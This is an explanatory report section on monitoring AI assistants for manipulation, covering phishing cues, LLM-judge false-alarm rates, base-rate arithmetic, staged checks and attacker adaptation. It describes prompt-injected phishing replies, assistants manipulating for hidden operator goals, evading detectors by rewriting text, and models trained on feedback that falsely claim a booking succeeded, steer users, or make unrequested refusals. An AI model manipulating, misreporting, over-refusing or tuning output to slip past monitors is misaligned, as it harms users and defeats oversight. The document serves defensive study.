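Suppose one alert in ten is fake, so the odds that an alert is fake are 1 to 9 before anyone reads it. The likelihood ratios of the shared features multiply to 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a chance of only one in seven. If the alert also asks for a one-time code, that request multiplies the odds by another 60, to 90 to 9, and the alert is about 91% likely to be fake. Nearly all of the increase comes from the request for the code.

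Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features occur independently among fake alerts and among genuine ones. But a message with a deadline usually also tells the reader to do something, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the same evidence twice. A developer can avoid this by training a model on the features together.

The absence of a cue is also evidence. In this example, 40% of fake alerts and 99% of genuine ones don't ask for a password or code, so the absence of such a request has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. The alert is then about 6% likely to be fake. This is reassuring, but the alert could still be fake, because a criminal might link to a fake login page and ask for the code there.

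The ratio for the code request is high because honest banks rarely ask for codes. If Northbank started asking customers to reply with codes, the request would soon be poor evidence of fraud. By never asking, the bank makes its messages easier to distinguish from a criminal's.

### From an inbox to an assistant

A monitor can't use an external sender as evidence, because every reply comes from the same assistant, usually at the user's request. In the Nebulon emails, an external sender had a likelihood ratio of 4.1. The monitor also can't use generic greetings or misspelled sender addresses, since these are absent from the assistant's replies.

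Authority is likely to be a poor cue because assistants sound authoritative most of the time. They state facts confidently, cite official guidance and tell people what to do, usually because someone asked them to. A manipulative reply written the same way wouldn't stand out.

Whether urgency is suspicious depends on the question. If a user says the kitchen smells of gas, an honest assistant should tell them to get out at once and call the emergency line. The same urgency would be odd in an answer about which headphones to buy. A monitor would therefore have to compare a reply with honest replies to similar questions, not with honest replies in general.

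The experiments described earlier give rough estimates for assistants. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, replies with a manipulative cue were about 3.4 times as common when the model was told to manipulate as when it was told not to deceive anyone. However, the model told not to deceive also had a covert goal, so its replies were not a sample of honest advice.

A cue with a high likelihood ratio can still be too rare to catch much manipulation. Sabour and colleagues gave one assistant a list of tactics, and it used urgency in only 3% of its financial replies. A monitor that flags only urgency would miss the other 97%, even if honest assistants never used it.

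A monitor can get stronger evidence by considering how the reply relates to what the user said. Jiang and colleagues' results for their best detector on a natural mixture of replies imply a false-positive rate of about 3% and a likelihood ratio of roughly 20, compared with 1.9 for the email model based on word lists. The comparison overstates the detector's advantage, because the two figures come from different tasks and every exploitative reply in that study contained a telltale sentence. Still, a sentence that turns a user's money worries into a reason to buy seems to be much stronger evidence of manipulation than a deadline.

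### Signs that still mean something

A request for a password, a one-time code or a full card number is probably the best of the old phishing cues to keep. Few honest replies need to ask for these, and a company could make the cue more reliable by ensuring that its assistant never asks for them. Requests for less sensitive information are harder to judge. A travel assistant may need a passport number to book a flight, and when the manipulated Bing Chat asked for a user's name, the question looked like ordinary conversation.

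In Radware's attack, the reply contained no request for credentials, because the form was on the linked page. The monitor would have to open that page to see the request, or pass the link to a program that could.

Discouraging a second opinion is another promising sign of manipulation, although the phishing studies did not measure it. An honest adviser usually loses nothing if the user calls the bank or asks a friend, but either could expose a scam. Still, a monitor shouldn't flag every reply that tells a user not to contact someone. "Don't call the number in that text message; call the one on your card" is good advice because it sends the user to a more trustworthy source, whereas the fake Northbank alert is meant to keep the customer from checking at all.

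A monitor that sees the user's request can also detect when the assistant changes the subject, as ChatGPT did in ChatGPhish by adding an account notice to a summary. But honest assistants also bring up things users didn't ask about, such as a dangerous interaction between two medicines or a deadline buried in a long email. A change of subject is more suspicious when it leads to a login page or a payment.

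The action requested in a message may be easier to recognise than the message's theme. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classified 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of them, but the requested action in 73.0% was to open a link. A monitor could therefore cover many different themes by checking the requested action.

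But a request to open a link is weak evidence on its own. Park and colleagues had no legitimate mail for comparison, and in the Nebulon emails a link had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The actions that attackers request can also change over time. Among phishing emails about invoices, the share that moved the victim to a phone call or other offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A monitor should therefore judge the requested action in context. For example, a link to a login page is normal after "How do I change my password?" but strange after "Summarise this article."

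These signs are useful for detecting replies meant to steal something. The paid recommendation of the Harrow suitcase has none of them, since it contains no request for credentials, stays on the subject and leaves the user free to ask anyone else. Even the request to buy doesn't stand out, because the user was already planning to spend money.

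## How often monitors raise false alarms, and what that means when manipulation is rare

In the Northbank example, an alert that asked for a one-time code was about 91% likely to be fake, but only because the example assumed that one alert in ten is fake. If one in 1,000 were fake, the same alert would be only 8% likely to be fake, so a monitor that flagged it would usually be wrong. How likely a flag is to be right therefore depends on how rare manipulation is and on how many harmless replies the monitor flags by mistake.

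Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr give detailed figures on such mistakes in *Unknown Unknowns*. They define a "hidden intention" as a covert agenda in a model's replies that can steer what users believe or do. They drew up ten categories of hidden intention from research on persuasion and influence. Some, such as emotional and commercial manipulation, are manipulation in the ordinary sense, but others are broader. "Safetyism" means refusing legitimate questions to avoid trouble for the company, and "unsafe coding practices" means suggesting insecure code to someone who is unlikely to check it.

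The researchers first looked for these behaviours in publicly available models. For each category, they sent three models five prompts likely to bring it out, and every model produced at least one example. This shows that the behaviours exist but not how common they are.

### A test set with known answers

To measure false alarms, Srivastav and colleagues needed replies they already knew were harmless or manipulative. They put two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, inside a program that made them manipulate only when a question was about a chosen topic. For commercial manipulation, one version promoted Mercedes when the question was about cars, and another promoted Lenovo when it was about laptops. Both answered other questions normally. Each category had two versions, each with 200 questions, about half of which triggered the manipulation. This produced about 4,000 replies in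 total.

Two of the study's authors and one other person checked 40 replies in each category without knowing which were meant to be manipulative. Their majority verdict matched the intended label for 87.5% to 100% of replies, depending on the category.

The researchers began with static classifiers, which turn each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its content and learn which patterns go with manipulation. These were very accurate on new replies about the topics in their training data, but they had mostly learned to recognise the topics. In the second version of a category, they often flagged normal answers and missed much of the manipulation. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell below 0.15 in several categories. They also tended to flag honest explanations of extremist views, which share much of their vocabulary with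 propaganda.

An LLM judge needs no training examples, so it can't become tied to a topic in this way. Srivastav and colleagues tested 11 judges. In the easiest condition, the instruction defined the one category of manipulation that the reply might contain. In the hardest, it asked about manipulation in general and defined none of the ten categories. They also tested three of the judges with all ten definitions at once.

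GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged an average of 10% of harmless replies when told which category to look for and 19% when given no definitions. Other judges' results changed more. Without definitions, Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the manipulative replies but flagged 66% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 3% of the harmless replies but missed 52% of the manipulative ones. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but this gave them no consistent advantage. The researchers read the reasoning of another such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to judge manipulative replies benign.

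The condition with all ten definitions is probably closest to how developers would set up a monitor, since they can list the kinds of manipulation they know about but can't predict which one a reply will contain. The table shows the false-positive rates in that condition.

| Category | What the model did in one version of the test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evaded questions about AI | 8% | 2% | 4% |
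| Authority bias | Claimed false credentials on legal questions | 27% | 12% | 15% |
| Safetyism | Refused harmless questions about pizza | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| Simulated consensus | Invented agreement about intermittent fasting | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Unsafe coding practices | Put security flaws in Python code | 60% | 87% | 22% |
| Commercial manipulation | Promoted Mercedes | 31% | 53% | 12% |
| Political manipulation | Promoted far-right views on immigration | 88% | 6% | 34% |
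| Selective personalisation | Tailored answers about electric cars to the user's existing views | 27% | 16% | 7% |
| Emotional manipulation | Made vulnerable users feel guilty about food | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Disinformation and bias | Made false claims about China | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Average | | 29% | 21% | 13% |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 about political manipulation but more about insecure code and commercial manipulation. It also caught only 3% of the strategically vague replies, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. o3 had a low average false-alarm rate but missed a third of all the manipulative replies. The study did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which was released later and might do considerably better.

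Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. GPT-4.1 flagged 1% of the harmless replies in the political set when it looked only for political manipulation, 25% when it had no definitions, and 88% when it had all ten definitions. More definitions give a judge more reasons to flag a reply, and a reply with no political manipulation might still have been evasive or one-sided in another way. The study would have counted a flag on such a reply as an error. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they also found that judges flagged plainly benign replies.

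The 13% for emotional manipulation may also be too high. When ten judges looked for that category alone, each flagged 8% to 12% of the harmless replies, which suggests that they flagged many of the same ones. In the sample that people checked, the majority disagreed with the intended label on 4 of the 40 replies in this category.

In other ways, the test was easy. The manipulation was overt, each manipulative reply was meant to contain one kind, and every conversation was a single exchange. Subtler manipulation would mainly lower recall, but making the monitor more sensitive to compensate would also cause more false alarms.

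### Calculating how many flags are right

About half of the test replies were manipulative, so even a judge with many false alarms could have respectable precision. A short formula gives the precision at any other base rate. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N replies, b·N are manipulative, and the monitor flags b·r·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N replies are harmless, and it flags (1 − b)·f·N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

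precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

GPT-4.1 had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 13% on emotional manipulation. Suppose a monitor with those rates checks a million replies, of which 1,000 are manipulative. It flags 900 of the manipulative replies, but also 129,870 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.7%, which means about 144 false alarms for every manipulative reply it catches.

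The table shows precision at other base rates, with recall kept at 90%.

| Share of replies that are manipulative | 13% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 8% |

Better recall would hardly help, since catching every manipulative reply would raise the example monitor's precision from 0.69% to only 0.76%. For half of its flags to be right, the share of replies it flags correctly, b·r, would have to equal the share it flags falsely, (1 − b)·f. With a base rate of one in 1,000 and the monitor's original recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm in every 1,110 harmless replies.

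A small test can't show that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.09%. When GPT-4.1 checked only for simulated consensus, it flagged none of 200 harmless replies. But a monitor that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless replies would also flag none of 200 about one time in 20. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, only about 6% of that monitor's flags would be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, a developer would need to test about 3,300 harmless replies without a single false alarm.

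False alarms also build up over a conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. Over a conversation of 28 harmless replies, the chance of no false alarms is 0.98^28, or about 57%, so the user has a 43% chance of at least one. If the monitor wrongly flagged 13% of harmless replies, that chance would be 98%. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a conversation about debt or illness may set off the monitor repeatedly. The false alarms would then be concentrated among fewer users, some of whom would get several.

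### How rare manipulation is

Published estimates of how often assistants manipulate people range from fewer than one in 1,000 conversations to about half, mainly because researchers have counted different things in very different conversations.

The high figure comes from *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tests models for dark patterns, or designs that steer people against their own interests. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including sycophancy, bias towards the developer's own products, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user has asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Language models judged the replies from 14 models and found dark patterns in 48% of the replies. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 79% for sneaking.

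Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so 48% is the rate under provocation, not in ordinary use. One of their six categories is harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes, which may not manipulate the user. The models they tested are now old. Other tests also favour difficult cases. OpenAI built one of its safety tests for GPT-5.4 around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

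For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", where, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. Severe cases appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

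This figure is not quite a base rate for manipulation either, because the assistant usually confirmed or built on something the user already believed, and the researchers could seldom tell whether it had done any harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people rarely come back to tell the assistant what happened. They also counted conversations, whereas an output monitor checks individual replies. If only one reply in a long conversation is manipulative, the rate per reply is lower than the rate per conversation.

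False alarms can also distort such estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the share it flagged includes any it flagged by mistake. It can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.076% of the harmless conversations, because it flagged only 0.076% of all conversations. But if it wrongly flagged even 0.04%, more than half of the apparent cases would be errors. The researchers compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one severity level, but that check is too coarse to rule out an error rate that small.

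An average over all conversations also hides large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. If 8% of replies in some setting were manipulative, about 38% of the flags from the monitor with 90% recall and a 13% false-positive rate would be correct. The actual share may be lower, because monitors seem most likely to flag sympathy as pressure in emotional conversations.

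An operator with a hidden goal can raise the base rate of manipulation further. The open-source models that Jiang and colleagues tested pushed the operator's option far more often when told to. Many of those pushes were ordinary sales talk, but a regulator investigating a business after complaints would still expect to find a much higher rate of manipulation than someone monitoring every assistant in the country. A monitor that is nearly useless for general surveillance may therefore be good enough for that investigation.

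### False alarms from filters already in use

Email filters face a similar problem, but the available figures give little information about false alarms. Google's 99.9% figure for Gmail measures recall, not how much genuine mail Gmail blocks by mistake. In phishing research, the false-positive rate depends heavily on the method. The model that Hamid and colleagues based on categories of wording flagged 46% of legitimate emails. Their model that used every word was accurate enough that, on a similar mix of emails, it would have flagged at most about 3% of the legitimate ones. Even at 3%, someone who receives 50 genuine emails a day would have one or two flagged by mistake.

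Classifiers that look for other harms in assistants' replies have reached much lower false-positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people from tricking Claude into explaining how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a December 2025 test on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't have been much higher than 0.05%. If a manipulation monitor had that rate and 90% recall, about 64% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of one in 1,000.

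Part of the difference comes from how developers set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier until it refused only 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection, then measured how many attacks got through. The judges in *Unknown Unknowns* gave only yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that gave scores could have a much lower false-positive rate than 13%, but we can't tell from the study how much manipulation it would still catch.

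Weapons are also easier to monitor for because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so a classifier can easily rule them out. It has more trouble with harmless questions on those subjects. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a much harder science test. Manipulation isn't confined to a subject, and shopping assistants, health assistants and companion chatbots all give harmless advice that resembles it. A manipulation monitor would therefore constantly have to classify cases like the harder chemistry questions.

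A developer may also accept false alarms deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its safeguards were triggered, correctly or not, in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology questions because it could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary questions reliably enough. The false-positive rate at launch therefore largely reflected how much risk Anthropic was willing to take. Users whose questions were blocked got an answer from a less capable model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, which reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its tests.

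### Checking suspicious replies a second time

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is used only to select replies for a closer look. Suppose the monitor with 90% recall and a 13% false-positive rate screens a million replies, 1,000 of them manipulative. It flags 130,770, including 900 that are manipulative. If a more careful check then catches 90% of those 900 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies it receives, 810 correct flags and about 1,300 false ones remain. A team of reviewers might be able to read that many, though not the original 130,000. Precision rises from 0.7% to 38%, and the more careful check has to read only 13% of the replies.

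Cunningham and colleagues built a system with two stages. The first is a probe on Claude's internals, which takes almost no computing power to run. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system combined the two scores to decide what to refuse. It refused only 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe had flagged. The whole system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which a language model read everything.

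The calculation with a million replies assumed that the second check would wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless replies it received. That is hard to achieve, because the first check has already wrongly flagged these replies and the second may repeat its mistakes. If the second check's false-positive rate were also 13%, precision would be under 5%.

A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than either did alone. An outside auditor without access to a probe could give the second check evidence the first lacked, such as the web page the assistant had read or the shop's catalogue. Reading this material for every reply would be slow and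 intrusive, so the auditor would read it only for replies the first check flagged. Jiang and colleagues propose a sequence of checks for auditors that uses only the conversation. One detector searches all replies for exploitative pushes, another confirms that a push uses the customer's situation, and the auditor separately considers whether the operator was behind it.

Screening lowers recall because conversations missed by the first check never reach the second. The screening model in *Who's in Charge?* kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so even a perfect second stage would have lost about one in ten. A second check also takes time. A reviewer working from logs can wait, but a tool like the one in *AI Watchdog* (2026), which interrupts the conversation when it detects a dark pattern, needs a result while the user is still there.

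### Counting flags over many replies

An auditor may be able to tell that an assistant is manipulative without knowing which flags are correct. Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 replies from each of two shopping assistants. One is honest, and 5% of the other's replies are manipulative. A monitor with 90% recall and a 13% false-positive rate would flag about 1,300 replies from the honest assistant and 1,685 from the other. Chance would rarely move either number by more than about 75, so the difference of 385 is clear, even though only about a quarter of the flags on the manipulative assistant are correct.

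Comparing how many replies the monitor flags from each assistant works when one of them manipulates people habitually, as an assistant with a hidden sales goal might, but it works poorly when manipulation is rare. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, the monitor would flag about 1,300 replies from one assistant and 1,308 from the other, and the auditor would need roughly 1.5 million replies from each to tell them apart.

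The comparison also assumes that the monitor makes mistakes equally often on both assistants. An honest assistant that sells health insurance might set off more false alarms than one that sells suitcases because its customers are more worried. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking both assistants the same questions.

Developers already use such counts to compare models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, in conversations chosen to represent real use. A reply counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task. The monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall on a separate test set. Unlike an output monitor, it also read the models' private reasoning. Some of the flags were surely wrong, but the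 difference between the models is still informative if the monitor raised false alarms about equally often on both.

A monitor can also count flags within one conversation and warn the user only after several. With a 2% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least three false alarms in 28 harmless replies is about 1.8%, compared with 43% for at least one. The reduction would be smaller if false alarms clustered in particular conversations. Waiting for a third flag suits cases where an assistant pressures someone over a long conversation about money, but it would miss ChatGPhish, where the fake account notice appears only once.

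## Whether detection holds when the attacker adapts

The recall figures so far come from fixed tests, where the manipulative replies don't change in response to the monitor. A real attacker can rewrite a flagged message and try again, and only one version has to get through.

### The chance of at least one miss

If an attacker tries n versions of a message, and a monitor catches each version with probability r, independently of the others, the monitor catches all of them with probability r^n and misses at least one with probability 1 − r^n.

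| Versions tried | 90% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The monitor only makes a difference if the planted text first fools the assistant. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to steal data through ChatGPT fail because the assistant refuses. But if an assistant obeyed planted text half the time, as ChatGPT did with the restructuring email, and the monitor missed 10% of the resulting replies, each attempt would have a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be about 40%.

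The formula overstates the danger when attempts resemble each other. If a monitor always gives the same text the same score, sending that text ten times is no better than sending it once. The formula also overstates the danger when recall varies between kinds of attack. If a monitor catches 99% of versions for half of all attacks and 81% for the other half, its average recall is 90%, but the average chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 49%, not 65%. But an attacker who can see which versions failed can learn from them and may do better than the formula predicts.

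### Phishing that language models have rewritten

Phishing researchers have tested detectors on messages rewritten by a language model. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), simple paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of two traditional statistical detectors by 5.3 and 6.1 percentage points, and GPT-4's by 3.2 points. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which rewriting substantially reduced the accuracy of filters in everyday use, including Gmail's.

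Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten detectors for their *SoK* review of AI-written phishing, a different paper from the 2022 *SoK* on phishing victims. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop.

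A more controlled test used the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways. SecureNet scored 0.74 on one set of rewrites and 0.46 on another. A detector called ScamLLM scored 0.57 on the first set and 0.01 on the second, so a developer who had tested it only on the first would not have seen how badly it could fail.

Developers' own tests can mislead in the same way. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector, built on a language model called T5, that identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. What appears to be the same detector did no better than chance on the AI-written messages that Chen and colleagues collected.

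Their review also shows that a cue can stop working even if no attacker removes it. They scored messages on 21 pairs of persuasion principles, such as authority combined with scarcity. Among human-written messages, phishing scored higher than harmless mail on every pair. Among AI-written messages, phishing scored slightly higher on only two pairs and slightly lower on 12. Language models had raised the scores of both kinds of message, but for most pairs they raised those of harmless mail more. This is a bad sign for monitors that count such cues in an assistant's replies, because a language model writes all the replies, honest or not.

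### Advertisements that detectors should not notice

The closest thing to a public contest between manipulative assistants and monitors is Touché, a series of shared tasks in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. In 2025, some teams wrote advertisements into AI answers, others tried to detect such advertisements, and several did both. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

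Each entry in the writing task contained 367 answers to 100 queries, which the organisers ran through a detector that the teams could not see. The detector missed 27.9% of the advertisements in the most successful entry, compared with 0.4% in a simple baseline where the organisers had added a stock sentence to each answer. The organisers read up to 100 answers per entry and found that the vast majority were valid and relevant, so the teams had not escaped detection by writing nonsense.

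In the detection task, the best detector caught 75.8% of the advertisements, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. The runner-up's flags were correct 98.3% of the time, but it caught fewer than half of the advertisements. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 on the team's own test data, compared with 0.773 in the official test.

In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) tested an advertisement detector through several rounds of adaptation. Their first detector was about 98% accurate on new examples from the collection they had trained it on. When they wrote advertisements in a wider range of styles, it caught only 33% to 35% of them. This resembles the failure of the static classifiers in *Unknown Unknowns* when the topic changed. Retraining on varied examples raised recall to between 89% and 92%, but tuning the advertisements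 against the retrained detector lowered it to between 46% and 62%.

Detectors withstand a change of style alone more easily. In their later study of advertising styles, Heineking and colleagues also varied which language models wrote the advertisements. In the hardest of the nine tests for each detector, recall fell from 94% to 63% for a small language model and from 91% to 43% for a simpler program based on individual words. But the best of the detectors that mark an advertisement's exact location caught at least 98.8% of advertisements in every test. This is the most encouraging result for defenders, although the study's simulated advertisers never adjusted their text in response to the detector, whereas Kim and colleagues did.

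In the next edition, Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, teams detect, locate and remove advertisements but don't write them. The edition should therefore produce better blockers without testing them against opponents who adapt.

### Whether evasion costs persuasive power

A monitor that determined attackers can evade may still protect users if evading it requires making messages less persuasive. The detection tests above don't show whether it does, because they measured how often messages were flagged, not how often users clicked or bought something.

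Research on political persuasion suggests that an attacker could give up emotional pressure and lose little persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to persuade. Other strategies drawn from psychology were less persuasive. Across 91,000 conversations, the strategies that produced the most checkable claims also tended to persuade best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups of human and AI persuaders.

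Those claims may persuade for some reason other than their quality. The 2026 study could not separate three explanations: each claim added something, more claims made it likelier that one would suit the listener, or a long list made the case look strong. In all three cases, a monitor that looks for fear and guilt would miss this method. The experiments by Google DeepMind and by Sabour and colleagues offer similar evidence, since assistants instructed to use manipulative tactics were mostly no more effective than assistants given only a hidden goal.

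An assistant that hides its persuasion may also persuade less. In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, telling the persuasive assistant to conceal its aim cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, compared with 22.4% in an ordinary search. Concealment therefore removed about half of the assistant's effect, which is a substantial loss. However, the assistant was hiding its aim from shoppers rather than from a monitor, and even with concealment, people chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as in an ordinary search.

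How much persuasiveness an attacker loses by adapting probably depends on how good a case they could make honestly. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), a language model made fallacious arguments more emotional by changing their wording or adding a sentence, and people became worse at recognising the fallacies. Costello and colleagues found that models promoting conspiracy theories were far less effective when they had to stick to accurate information. Someone with a bad argument seems to need emotion or falsehood more than someone with a decent one. An operator who wants to sell the Harrow suitcase can switch to calm, true statements about its weight and warranty and may lose very little. A criminal imitating a bank still has to get the customer's code, and has no true reason to offer for handing it over.

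The evidence from phishing is incomplete. Chen and colleagues compared AI-written phishing that two leading detectors both caught with phishing that one of them missed. Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages, depending on which language model wrote them, and requests for information were 17 to 28 points less common. Nobody tested whether readers would still have complied with the missed messages. The review also cites a Microsoft report that AI-enabled phishing campaigns reached click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional ones. This suggests AI-written phishing can be very effective, but it compares the best AI result with a typical traditional campaign and doesn't measure how many of those emails a filter would have caught.

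A monitor may do some good even if it only changes the style of an attack. Heineking and colleagues found emotional advertisements significantly easier to detect than factual ones in 20 of 28 comparisons, so a detector would push advertisers towards prices and product features. The user would still not know that someone had paid for the recommendation, but they or a fact-checking program could check its claims against a catalogue. A monitor for emotional pressure is therefore worth having even if it often fails to stop the sale, as long as nobody treats an unflagged reply as honest.

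### Pressure without an attacker

A model can also learn to get past a judge that nobody is trying to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or political questions. Some users with personal problems wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the models learned to provide it.

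The model did this even when only 2% of users would reward it. It learned to recognise those users from details of their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the susceptible ones, and would usually see only a few. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

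Williams and colleagues then tried filtering the training data. Before each round of training, they removed conversations in which GPT-4o-mini judged the model's behaviour harmful. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the results were worse than they had expected.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The model trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the training data was filtered, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had removed the lies from the data but left the subtler steering, which still earned better ratings than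 admitting the error.

The judge detected most of the harmful replies about personal problems and politics. But the model could still become harmful in those conversations by learning from the borderline replies the judge let through.

The experiments used simulated users and small models that are now old, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But the mechanism is more general. Each round of training produces many replies, removes those the judge rejects and reinforces the rest, which gives the model thousands of attempts at passing. A developer who trains on a monitor's verdicts should therefore keep at least one different monitor out of training, to check whether manipulation has declined or only become harder for the first monitor to detect.

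### What defenders can do

Retraining on varied examples helps, as Jiang and colleagues found when they retrained detectors on several kinds of sales instruction. But a developer's own examples may not be varied enough. The retrained detector that caught around 90% of Kim and colleagues' own untuned advertisements caught only 48% in the official Touché test, where other people had chosen the advertisements.

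A detector may be harder to evade if it learns features that the attacker can't easily change. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* cites a detector trained only on ordinary phishing and harmless emails that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its use of signs of social engineering, which carried over despite the different writing style. Cleaning up the text first can also undo cruder disguises. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes a detector that corrects spelling and splits joined words before classifying a message, and reports an accuracy of 94%. Neither technique would help against a well-written reply that misleads by omission.

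An attacker can less easily hide manipulation by spreading it across a conversation if the monitor reads the whole conversation. In the AI-written phone scams that Chen and colleagues analysed, the average score for appeals to reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the scammer's first turn to 0.61 by the sixth. A monitor that judged only the opening would miss much of this.

A long conversation also gives the monitor more chances to detect manipulation. If manipulation takes six replies and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. With a false-positive rate of 1% per reply, it would flag about 6% of harmless six-reply conversations.

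Keeping the monitor secret prevents an attacker from testing against it directly. Kim and colleagues' own detector caught about half of the advertisements they had tuned against it. When they entered advertisements tuned in the same way at Touché, the organisers' hidden detector caught 86%, though it may just have been a better detector. Secrecy does not guarantee protection, because tuning against one detector can also weaken another. Another of the team's detectors, which they had not used for tuning, went from catching at least 83% to between 52% and 66%. It shared some training data with the detector they had tuned against, which probably gave the two similar weaknesses.

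For the same reason, switching between monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. Heineking and colleagues found that, in the most similar pair of detectors they compared, both missed 45% of the advertisements that at least one missed. If two detectors with that overlap each missed 10% of advertisements, using them together would still miss about 6%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Very different detectors can catch more of what the other misses. On phishing written by one DeepSeek model, SecureNet caught 7.4% and a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's overall score on that test was poor, so it must also have flagged many harmless messages.

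A platform can keep its monitor on its own servers, but a browser extension has to run on the user's computer or send text to a service that anyone can use. An operator could install the extension and test as many replies as it liked before showing one to a customer, so a publicly available monitor will probably need more frequent updates than a private one.

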